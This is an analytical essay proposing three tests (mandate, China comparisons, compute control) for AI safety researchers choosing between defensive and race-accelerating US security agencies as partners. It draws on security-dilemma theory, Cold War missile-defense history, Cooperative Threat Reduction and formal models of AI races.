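# How to tell defensive from race-accelerating security agencies when choosing partners for AI safety

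## Security agencies, the AI race and the three tests

Several US government offices that deal with national security now test, buy, build or control advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious accidents or helping attackers, sometimes want to partner with one of these offices by sharing information, testing models together, placing staff there, or asking Congress to give it new powers. Setting aside the objection that they should avoid security agencies altogether, they have to decide which office to approach. An office with a defensive mission succeeds when attacks, accidents or thefts do not happen. Other offices have a race-accelerating mission, which is to help the United States build or deploy a capability sooner, and their success gives rivals reason to hurry too. A safety researcher who gives a race-accelerating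 office a good testing method may mostly help it deploy faster.

A department does many jobs at once, so it is more useful to assess the unit, meaning the office inside the department that would be the actual partner. In November 2025, for example, President Trump gave the Department of Energy the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025) describes the job as joining the national laboratories' scientists, supercomputers and data into one research system. The same department contains the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons and also runs programs to keep nuclear material away from terrorists.

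The title of Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), includes both innovation and security. Among other things, the order deals with models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. An office that follows such a text could prioritize either goal.

### The security dilemma

The worry about race-accelerating offices comes from an old idea in international relations. In 1950 the German scholar John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for the situation in which steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, so both arm. Suppose a country builds missiles purely to deter an invasion. Its neighbor cannot check the motive, which could change with a new government anyway, so the neighbor builds missiles too. The first country then sees those missiles as proof that it was right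 to worry. Both have spent a great deal of money and are less secure, even though neither intended to attack.

Most later writing on the security dilemma starts from the work of the American political scientist Robert Jervis. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he argued that the dilemma's severity depends on two things.

One factor is whether attack or defense has the advantage. Jervis asked whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. He also asked whether, with the forces it already has, the state is better off striking first or absorbing the blow. When attack is cheaper than defense and the first strike decides the war, a frightened state has to move early, even if it has no aggressive aims.

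The other factor is whether anyone can tell attack from defense. Fortresses cannot advance into another country, so a state that can protect itself with them need not alarm its neighbors, and an aggressor reveals itself by buying other weapons. Jervis did not think this distinction was easy to draw. In 1973, Egypt could attack Israeli forces only because its anti-aircraft missiles, which seem about as defensive as a weapon can be, covered the battlefield. The same problem applies to security agencies, where one unit's protective work can free another unit to attack.

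Putting the two together gives four cases:

- Attack has the advantage, and nobody can tell attack from defense. This is the worst case. A state cannot protect itself without threatening others, and waiting is risky, so arms races and pre-emptive wars come easily.
- Defense has the advantage, but nobody can tell the two apart. The dilemma still operates, more mildly, because a state can be reasonably safe with forces that are too weak to conquer anyone. Jervis thought that most of history looked like this.
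- Attack has the advantage, and observers can tell the two apart. Strictly there need be no dilemma, since a peaceful state can choose arms that frighten nobody. But aggression may pay, so peaceful states have to watch for warning signs and be ready to respond.
- Defense has the advantage, and observers can tell the two apart. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and a state that does buy them has announced its intentions.

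Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds a flaw in a program for its owner to fix will find the same flaw for an attacker. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, treat this as a central obstacle to arms control. Artificial general intelligence is roughly AI that can do a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people can. Two of the contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are so entangled, and often so alike in function, that an inspector would have to see a state's military and commercial secrets to verify anything. Nuclear technology was easier to verify because it has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would deliberately make military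 systems recognizable, for instance with watermarks or distinct hardware.

Whether AI favors attack or defense is less settled. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects AI to make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier, which would favor attack. James Fearon, a political scientist, also worries about weapons spreading to small groups. But Fearon doesn't expect AI to give nuclear-armed states a reliable disarming first strike or a perfect shield against one another. That would leave the great powers roughly in the position Jervis described in 1978, when he treated mutual nuclear deterrence as equivalent to an advantage for defense because an attacker can expect destruction in return.

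If Vaynman and Volpe are right, AI belongs in one of the two cases where nobody can tell attack from defense, and examining the models more closely will not help much. Agencies are easier to assess because they have a founding order, a budget and usually a director who gives speeches about the agency's purpose. Someone choosing a partner can learn a good deal from these sources even when examining the technology reveals nothing.

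### Why racing may be dangerous, and why falling behind may be worse

The plainest way for a race to raise the risk from AI is through less testing. Checking a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, for dangerous abilities or hidden faults takes time. If a rival is close behind, that time may cost the lead. A developer who would otherwise have waited trims the checks, or runs them and ships anyway. Deployment also comes earlier, so soldiers or analysts start to depend on a system before anybody knows how it fails. Then the rival responds. It sees the early deployment, assumes the worst about whatever remains secret, and cuts its own testing. This is the security dilemma again, with corners cut in place of missiles built. (Researchers have also put the trade between speed and safety into a formal model.)

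In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage argues that fierce rivalry rewards companies and countries for skimping on safety and security, and that the consequences get worse as systems get stronger, from flawed consumer products today to catastrophic security failures later. Brundage already sees this corner-cutting in the commercial sector. That is decent evidence about companies but weaker evidence about government offices, which do not need to win customers and sometimes have slow testing rules of their own. An office could still import the companies' habits by rewarding its suppliers for speed, and I suspect this is the more likely way for corner-cutting to reach government.

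The opposing view, which the US government officially backs, is that falling behind is the greater danger. The Genesis Mission order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), declares America "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. Roughly, the argument is that advanced AI will bring great military and economic power, and that China will pursue it whether or not the United States slows down. American restraint would therefore change who gets there first but do little to reduce the danger. Supporters also argue that a comfortable lead gives a country time to test its systems, while a country that is behind has no room for caution and little say over the rules.

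People who disagree about this mostly disagree about three factual questions: whether China would slow down if the United States did, whether the leader would use its lead to be cautious or keep racing, and how much harm falling behind would do. On the third, Fearon argues that if nuclear deterrence survives, a country that is behind in AI may lose a lot of influence and income, but a rival still cannot safely invade it. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a state that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive edge may attack anyway. Claims that a decisive edge is near are therefore risky even when they are false.

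Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, defends speed on different grounds. She sees danger in the long period before general AI arrives, when states are guessing at each other's progress and can easily miscalculate. She argues that a faster and more transparent race would shorten that period. She does not claim that coming second would be a disaster, and her argument depends heavily on transparency. Security agencies that speed up in secret would hasten the race without making states' progress clearer to each other.

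People can choose a partner without resolving any of this, but they need to know whether an office is defensive or race-accelerating. Someone who thinks falling behind is worse may knowingly accept a race-accelerating office, while someone on Brundage's side will usually refuse one.

### The units and their changing names

The four parts of the government that matter most here are the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy and the Department of Commerce. The table lists their main AI units. Some of these groups overlap. The National Security Agency, for example, is both an intelligence agency and part of the Pentagon.

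| Part of government | Unit and its work | Earlier names | Name in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Central AI office, which supplies AI tools to the military | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | Super Intelligence Office (SIO) |
| Intelligence agencies | Agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive US government networks; it opened a center for AI security in 2023 | None | National Security Agency (NSA) |
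| Energy | Program that applies AI and the national laboratories' computers to science | None | Genesis Mission |
| Energy | Agency for nuclear weapons and for preventing their spread | None | National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) |
| Commerce | Center that tests AI models | US AI Safety Institute, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
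| Commerce | Bureau that controls exports of sensitive technology, including AI chips | Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), until 2002 | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) |

The Commerce testing center has changed its name twice. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies CAISI as the renamed US AI Safety Institute, and *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) gives the current name, which has an extra S and no longer mentions AI. The Pentagon also has two names in use. Trump ordered the Department of Defense to call itself the Department of War in 2025, but only Congress can formally change the name.

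The newest names come from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026 (White House, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order covers letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

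*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump pitched the new term at the UN General Assembly about a week before signing, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his followers on Truth Social, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence".

The term's definition matters more to anyone reading agency documents. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability. In the order, it means whatever US law already defined as AI: a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. This definition includes ordinary spam filters, so a super intelligence program announced by a federal office may be something the office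 would have called an AI program in August. The definition may change, because the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress.

Agencies have followed the order unevenly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that both terms were in use in early December. The Energy Department announced Genesis Mission awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list still had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying artificial intelligence. Anyone looking for an office's documents has to search under both terms and every name the office has had. The Super Intelligence Force, a separate body Trump set up, is also easy to confuse with the Pentagon's Super Intelligence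 Office.

A new name is weak evidence of a new mission. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that when the Pentagon renamed its AI office on November 13, it promised that existing programs and partnerships would continue without interruption. The mission statement in the same announcement is more useful than the name. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, described its mission as using the technology "to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain", which a reader can compare with the office's orders and budget.

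After the renaming, the office also disclosed less about its leadership. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that its redesigned website listed only two leaders, Stanley and a deputy, where earlier versions had named more. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran its flagship program, Maven Smart System. Outsiders need these details to judge an office from public documents, and they may have to get them from older copies of the site or from Congress.

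### The three tests

Each test puts one question to a unit:

1. Does the unit's mandate, meaning what a law, order, budget or strategy tells it to do, direct it to prevent attacks, accidents and thefts, or to field capability by putting it into the hands of people who will use it in operations?
2. When the unit compares the United States with China, does it use the comparison to find and fix weaknesses, or to argue for building and deploying faster?
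3. Does the unit control frontier compute, meaning enough advanced AI chips in one system to train or widely run a frontier model?

A unit gets a grade of defensive, mixed or race-accelerating on each of the three tests, and the grades can differ. For example, an office might have a protective mandate and use modest language about China but also have one of the largest computers in the country.

The mandate test distinguishes defensive agencies from offensive ones, as Jervis wanted observers to do with armies. The China test concerns the spiral of escalation, because an agency that justifies haste by pointing to a rival gives that rival a reason to speed up. Compute has its own test because good intentions may not last. Jervis pointed out that a state cannot rest its safety on a neighbor's present goodwill, because the neighbor's leaders and their aims may change. Similarly, an agency keeps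 its chips when a cautious director leaves.

The tests are a proposal based on this older theory, not an established method. Jervis was writing about states and their weapons, and his reasoning may not apply to offices inside one government. For example, officials in Beijing may not care which American office bought a system if they assume that any of them can use it. Checking the tests against past cases with known outcomes gives some idea of how well the reasoning applies.

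## First test: is the agency told to defend or to field capability?

A unit's mandate is usually spread over several documents: the law or presidential order that created it, a later strategy that sets its priorities, the budget that limits what it can do, and the reviews that show its managers which results count. These can conflict, so it helps to read them in a fixed order.

### Reading a mandate

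1. Start with the founding law or order, and look at the tasks before the preamble. A 1991 law created what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, through which the Pentagon pays to secure and destroy weapons in other countries. Nikitin and Woolf (2014), in *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, list its three purposes: destroying nuclear, chemical and other weapons, safeguarding them on the way to destruction, and setting up checks against their spread. All three are preventive. It also matters who can change the text. Only Congress can amend a law, while a new president can revoke an executive order on the first day.

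2. Read the current strategy, because it can redirect a unit while the law stays the same. In the Department of War's *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026), officials repeatedly explain changes in the 2027 request as a realignment with the 2026 National Defense Strategy.

3. Find the unit's budget lines and compare them with last year's and with their neighbors. The Pentagon posts its budget books on its comptroller's public website. In the same justification book, Cooperative Threat Reduction falls from $282.8 million in 2026 to a requested $221.3 million in 2027, a cut of 22%. Training with foreign forces rises by about half. Security cooperation as a whole falls 17%, so much of the cut to threat reduction may be general trimming. These are also only requests, and as CBS News' *Trump's 2027 budget asks Congress for $1.5 trillion in defense spending*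 points out, Congress can end up far from what the president proposed.

4. Find out how superiors judge the unit's managers. Performance plans, scorecards and testimony to Congress are the usual places to look. Prevention is hard to count, since an attack that never happened leaves no record, so defensive units tend to count the things they have fixed or secured. A unit whose job is fielding counts users, deliveries or days, as parts of the Pentagon now do with AI.

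5. Ask who receives the product, and whether the unit can stop a deployment. A report on a dangerous fault does some good if it goes to an engineer who has to fix the fault. If it goes to a program manager who may file it and ship anyway, it may do very little. A written power to delay or refuse is good evidence, and a record of having used that power is better.

When these sources conflict, the law settles what the unit may do, and no partnership should depend on work that Congress has forbidden. But most founding laws leave a lot of discretion, and where they do, the budget and the performance measures are better guides than the mission statement. A mission statement is easy to write and can please everyone. Money is limited, so funding one task usually means taking money from another. Performance measures affect people's careers, so a manager whose promotion depends on delivering within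 90 days will see a safety review as a delay.

An agency's budget and its performance measures can also conflict. Suppose an office spends four-fifths of its budget on testing AI models, but its director is evaluated on how many models the office approves. The office will do the testing, but the director will want the models to pass. That office deserves a grade of mixed.

A small budget line does not show that a task is unimportant, because ten analysts who can block a deployment cost much less than a room of AI chips. Changes in spending over time and the split between tasks within one unit are more informative than raw totals.

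### What earns each grade

A unit is defensive on this test if it spends most of its money on preventing attacks, accidents or thefts, its managers are accountable for preventing them, and its findings reach somebody who can act on them. It is race-accelerating if its managers are mainly accountable for building or fielding capability sooner. It is mixed if both kinds of work have substantial funding or performance measures. The National Security Agency is the best-known mixed case.

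The sentences in this table are invented, but they resemble the language of real mandates.

| Invented mandate sentence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The Office shall find flaws in AI systems that federal agencies use, and report each year how many it has fixed." | Defensive | The measure is fewer openings for attackers |
| "The Center shall test new models for dangerous abilities and may bar agencies from using any that fail." | Defensive | The Center can stop a deployment |
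| "The Office shall put AI tools in the hands of every combat command within 90 days." | Race-accelerating | The task is fielding, with a deadline |
| "The Office shall accelerate the safe and responsible adoption of AI across the force." | Race-accelerating | The task is to accelerate, and no money or measure supports "safe" |
| "The Directorate shall defend the nation by keeping its autonomous weapons ahead of any rival's." | Race-accelerating | Defense is the stated purpose, but the task is to build weapons faster than a rival |
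| "The Command shall develop AI to protect military networks and to enter foreign ones." | Mixed | Both tasks are real, and the same tools may serve both |
| "The Bureau shall help American AI companies win federal contracts and certify that their models are secure." | Mixed | The Bureau supports and restrains the same companies |

The fourth sentence is probably the easiest to misread, because it contains the words a safety researcher hopes to find. It would rate as mixed if the next clause gave a named official a budget for safety testing and the authority to hold back a tool that failed.

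### Agencies that promote and police the same thing

The Bureau in the last row is invented, but many real agencies have combined responsibility for safety with a conflicting job. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it in 1974. The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore oil drilling while leasing the seabed to drillers and collecting revenue from them. The Interior Department broke it up after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Japan moved its nuclear regulator out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima meltdown. Critics of all three agencies argued that they had neglected safety for the sake of their other job.

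Famous disasters are a poor sample, though. In *Structured to Fail?*, the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan (2012) checked whether the pattern holds across the US government. The White House budget office had rated nearly every federal program between 2002 and 2008, partly on whether it achieved its goals. Carrigan combined those ratings into a score from 0 to 100 for each of 144 agencies, giving larger programs more weight. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with some other major function averaged 47.9. The 106 that only regulated, or did not regulate at all, averaged 56.9. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for funding and for either the agency's political leaning or its parent department.

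More surprisingly, the combined agencies scored 49.0 on their regulatory programs and 48.2 on everything else. On average, they did both jobs badly rather than sacrificing regulation to the other.

Confusion about priorities explains some of this. Staff at the combined agencies were a little less likely to strongly agree that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals (29%, against about 32% elsewhere), but the performance gap remained after Carrigan accounted for that. Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), finds that agencies with many programs struggle largely because they are more likely to have to support and restrain the same target at once. An AI office has this problem if it recruits a company as a supplier and also judges whether the company's model is safe, but not simply because it runs a scholarship program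 alongside its model testing.

Carrigan's close study of the Minerals Management Service gives reason to doubt that safety researchers should always prefer a separate watchdog. The agency's revenue collectors worked largely apart from the people who regulated drilling, so revenue collection explains little of the lax oversight. Leasing and safety regulation did overlap, but the agency's tilt toward drilling came mostly from political pressure and public demand for more energy, which a separate regulator would also have faced. The Interior Department had combined the functions because its older bureaus had failed to coordinate them. In a formal model, *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), Carrigan shows that one organization can do better than two when the tasks depend on each other. Testing AI models could easily be such a task, because testers need access to the people who build and deploy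 the models.

This evidence has limits. The ratings came from President George W. Bush's budget office, and agencies with more conservative leanings scored noticeably higher. The ratings also measure how well an agency meets its own goals. As a reviewer for the Cato Institute observed, critics might object that a regulator could score well by efficiently destroying an industry. The study compares different agencies at one time, so it cannot prove that merging two functions lowered any agency's performance. Its findings also apply less directly to the many security offices that regulate nobody.

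Even so, a grade of mixed doesn't guarantee that half of the unit shares a safety researcher's goals. Before working with such a unit, the researcher should find out whether its two jobs have the same target, and whether the pressure to favor one job comes from inside the unit or from the officials above it.

### Missile defense and multiple warheads

A mandate shows what a government wants from a unit, but rivals respond to what the unit produces. The history of antiballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, is a cautionary example of this difference.

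In the 1960s the Soviet Union built a missile defense system around Moscow, which Western analysts called Galosh. Soviet thinking then held that missile defense was moral and nuclear offense immoral, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). (The Archive is a private research group that obtains declassified documents.) American planners saw the system as an obstacle to retaliation, and by 1968 they had aimed more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of the country's intercontinental missiles, at Soviet missile defenses. Yet Galosh could handle only six or seven incoming missiles, and a White House staff member had advised in 1966 that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm it.

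Robert McNamara, then the US defense secretary, described the mechanism in a September 1967 speech, transcribed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He argued that if the United States put a heavy ABM system across the country, the Soviets would have a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. In *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case". He had done this himself in 1962. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) quotes him advising President Kennedy that year to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, double it, and buy that. The 1967 speech also announced a smaller American ABM system, ostensibly against China.

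The best-known American weapon of this period was the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. The extra warheads exhaust a defender's interceptors. Officials gave contradictory accounts of how far Galosh led to MIRVs, and its role is disputed. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, telling Congress in 1969 that the country had to hedge against more Soviet defenses. It also quotes Defense Secretary James Schlesinger testifying in 1974 that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if there were no ABM.

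But *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the early decisions, makes a good argument that targeting came first. In 1961 and 1962, planners found they had more targets than Minuteman missiles. Melvin Laird, another defense secretary, told senators that money for MIRV research had started before anyone knew about Galosh, but in 1985 he listed the Soviet ABM system among the reasons for MIRVs. McNamara then used the ABM argument in policy debates, partly because MIRVs helped him resist the generals' requests for an American ABM system and more missiles. The Soviet defense therefore gave officials a respectable reason to keep paying for MIRVs, though it did not prompt their development.

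In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited ABM systems, which removed most of that reason. According to the same case study, the Nixon administration never seriously considered giving up MIRVs. Anyone who had judged the program by its public justification would have expected it to end, but its budget correctly indicated that it would continue. By the mid-1970s American intercontinental missiles carried about 2,200 warheads. The Soviet Union, which deployed its first MIRVs in 1974, was adding about 500 warheads a year to its own force, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). In *MIRV* (1976), a classified history, Daniel Buchonnet of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory considered why the Soviets wanted MIRVs when there were so few American defenses to penetrate. He acknowledged that the American MIRVs had "probably contributed to an escalation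 of the arms race", in a passage quoted in the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*.

McNamara's mechanism may not always hold. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021), missile defense mattered little in the Soviet missile decisions of 1969, since everyone understood that simple decoys could defeat it. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, concluded that the Soviets built up whether or not the United States did. The reaction is clearest on the American side, where planners assigned a hundred missiles to overcoming a Soviet defense that barely worked.

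The useful question for the mandate test is what a rival would have to build to get back to where it was before. For an ABM system, the obvious answer is more warheads. When there is an answer that specific, a unit with a defensive mandate should drop to mixed. A rival's complaint alone should not lower the grade, because governments complain about many things and their planners assume the worst. If a unit helps hospitals repair their software, a rival doesn't need to build anything in response. It would need to build a good deal if a unit used AI to shield the country from all retaliation, even if everyone who worked there wanted only to protect people. Golden Dome, the space-based missile shield that the 2027 budget request supports, raises the same question about missile defense itself.

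### Cooperative Threat Reduction

After a failed coup in Moscow in 1991, the Soviet Union was falling apart with about 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. That November, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million of its own budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. William Perry, a later defense secretary, called the program "defense by other means". Someone who judged departments as a whole would probably have ruled out the Pentagon as a partner for disarmament.

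The program published a running count of what it had eliminated. These figures come from the last update, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013).

| Item | Number around 1994 | Eliminated by May 31, 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
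| Submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 | 906 |

The program also improved security at 24 nuclear weapons storage sites and found civilian work for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus used its funding to give up the last nuclear weapons on their soil in 1995 and 1996. Lugar (2005) announced that in 2004 alone the Pentagon program destroyed 41 Soviet-built SS-18s, a kind of missile produced by the MIRV competition that could carry ten independently targeted warheads.

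The unit grades as defensive on all five steps, even from Russia's point of view. The law set preventive tasks, the Pentagon's leaders described the work as defense, and Congress provided about $300 million to $400 million a year for it. Managers reported weapons destroyed and sites secured. The recipients were the countries that held the weapons, and they had agreed to the work. Russia had nothing to rebuild in response, since arms control agreements already required it to dispose of many of these weapons. It could also withdraw its consent, and many of the projects in Russia wound down when the main agreement expired in June 2013.

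The scorecard's totals also include weapons that Russia would have scrapped anyway under the treaties, so they overstate what the program achieved. Some members of Congress doubted that every project improved American security, and some doubted Russia's commitment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2001). These objections concern how much good the program did, and give no reason to think that it sped up an arms race.

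Grading the Pentagon as a whole would have hidden all of this. The department has requested $1.45 trillion for 2027, including $350 billion that depends on separate legislation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026). Cooperative Threat Reduction would receive about one dollar in every 6,500. A unit that small can keep a different purpose from its department's, but it can also shrink or change direction without much public notice. The program began as an emergency response to the Soviet collapse, started addressing terrorism in the mid-1990s, and expanded around the world after Congress lifted its geographic limits in 2008. Nikitin and Woolf found that biological work made up nearly 60% of its budget request for 2014. The program was still defensive, but a missile security specialist who chose it because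 of the 1991 law would have found most of the money going to laboratories and disease surveillance.

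## Second test: what does the agency do with comparisons to China?

Russia had agreed to let Cooperative Threat Reduction in, so the program's managers never had to argue that America was falling behind. Most national security offices do argue that America is falling behind someone, and in AI that is usually China. The test is what an office concludes from the comparison. Mentioning China doesn't by itself count for or against an office, because people who guard government networks have to know what Chinese hackers can do, and people who buy weapons will always point to Chinese weapons.

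### Three uses of a comparison

An agency can use a comparison to China to warn of a threat. Such a warning describes something a rival can do, names the weakness this exposes, and recommends a repair, as in "Chinese hackers can now get past this login system, so replace it by March." These warnings appear in threat assessments, security advisories and test reports, and the better documents explain how sure the analysts are and what evidence would change their minds. An agency that mostly uses comparisons this way is defensive on this test.

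Officials can also use a comparison to argue for caution. If American models are well ahead, they can say that another month of testing will not lose the lead. Few officials get credit for a delay, so this argument seldom appears in strategy documents. It is more likely to appear in a decision to postpone a release or in testimony defending a slow program. The grade is again defensive if the office delays something and spends the time on testing, but not if it only boasts about the lead.

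Finally, an office can treat China's level as a target to beat, for example by aiming to have more drones than China or to field a model before China does. This use counts as race-accelerating, and it shows up in budget justifications, deadlines and speeches. Such an office often argues that it must speed up whether China is ahead or behind, either to catch up or to extend its lead.

A unit is mixed if it bases real decisions on both kinds of reasoning. It is harder to grade an office that issues what looks like a warning but whose only remedy is more of the same weapon for its own side. In practice, that office is treating the comparison as a target. Offices that use the comparison to slow China down, for instance by withholding technology, are also hard to grade. This lengthens the American lead without speeding up American deployment, so mixed is a reasonable starting grade, and the final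 one depends on what the government does with the extra time.

### A model of the race

A leader's caution may depend on how close it believes its rival to be, and on how much it fears losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put both factors into a simple model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It works like this:

- Each team has some capability, which it cannot change. It chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
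- A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins by building its AI first.
- The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

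Suppose two teams each know the other's capability. Let L be the gap between them, e their enmity, and s the leader's safety. The follower then has two options.

The follower can let the leader win. The leader's success has probability s and is worth 1 − e to the follower. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth nothing. The follower's expected value is therefore s × (1 − e).

The follower can instead cut corners on safety and win. Because it starts L behind, it gets the higher score only if its safety is below s − L. It will go no lower than it has to, so it succeeds with a probability of almost exactly s − L. Its own success is worth 1, so its expected payoff is also s − L.

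The follower will therefore leave the leader alone as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − L, which simplifies to s ≤ L/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = L/e, or 1 if L/e is more than 1. The paper gives the same formula for any number of teams, with L as the gap between the top two.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff, whichever it chooses |
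|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | About 0.17 | About 83% | About 0.07 |

The last column is a check on the algebra. In the top row, the follower gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by letting the leader win, and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 by undercutting it. If the leader were any safer, the follower would undercut it.

Halving enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 removes the danger completely, although neither team's technology has changed. Shrinking the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 makes a disaster likely. An official who compares the United States with China can affect both numbers, or at least what decision-makers believe about them. Describing Chinese success as a catastrophe raises enmity, and exaggerating Chinese capability shrinks the perceived lead. If the true lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, but an inflated estimate convinces the leader that its lead is only 0.1, the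 leader will cut its safety to 0.17. It then runs an 83% risk of disaster when a 50% risk would have been enough to hold off the follower. (This goes a step beyond the paper, where nobody has false information.)

The paper's best-known result is that information is dangerous. Its abstract puts this strongly, claiming that danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. The full results are less tidy. Armstrong and his coauthors draw each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum, where a high maximum means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Putting two teams into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

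| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in both rows, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this always holds in their model. The ranking of the other two conditions differs between the rows. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When everything is public, the winner is reckless if the second team is close behind. Which of these is more likely depends on the setting, so neither condition is always safer in the model. This comparison is the one that matters to governments that pay intelligence agencies, because they won't choose ignorance.

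Several of the model's assumptions fit government poorly. Each team decides only once, so no team can pause, watch whether its rival also pauses, and then decide again. Capability is a matter of luck in the model, but a security agency that sees a rival catching up will usually ask for more money to build capability. The model also treats each team as a single decision-maker, which leaves out offices that compete for a budget and might gain from a frightening comparison.

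### What later models change

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, call it extreme to assume that the tiniest advantage guarantees victory or that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, a slight lead makes a team only somewhat more likely to win. Publishing everyone's capabilities then leads teams that are far apart to compete less and teams that are close to cut corners. If luck plays a moderate part in who wins, the reduction in competition usually outweighs the corner-cutting, so public information is often safer than private. The published version, *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), reaches the same conclusion. It also notes that a state which overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and raise the risk for everyone.

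*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that learn about a technology over time. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. In this model, a large lead is not always reassuring. If enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with cruder technology, it will gamble, and the leader may hurry to finish before the gamble goes wrong. In that case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

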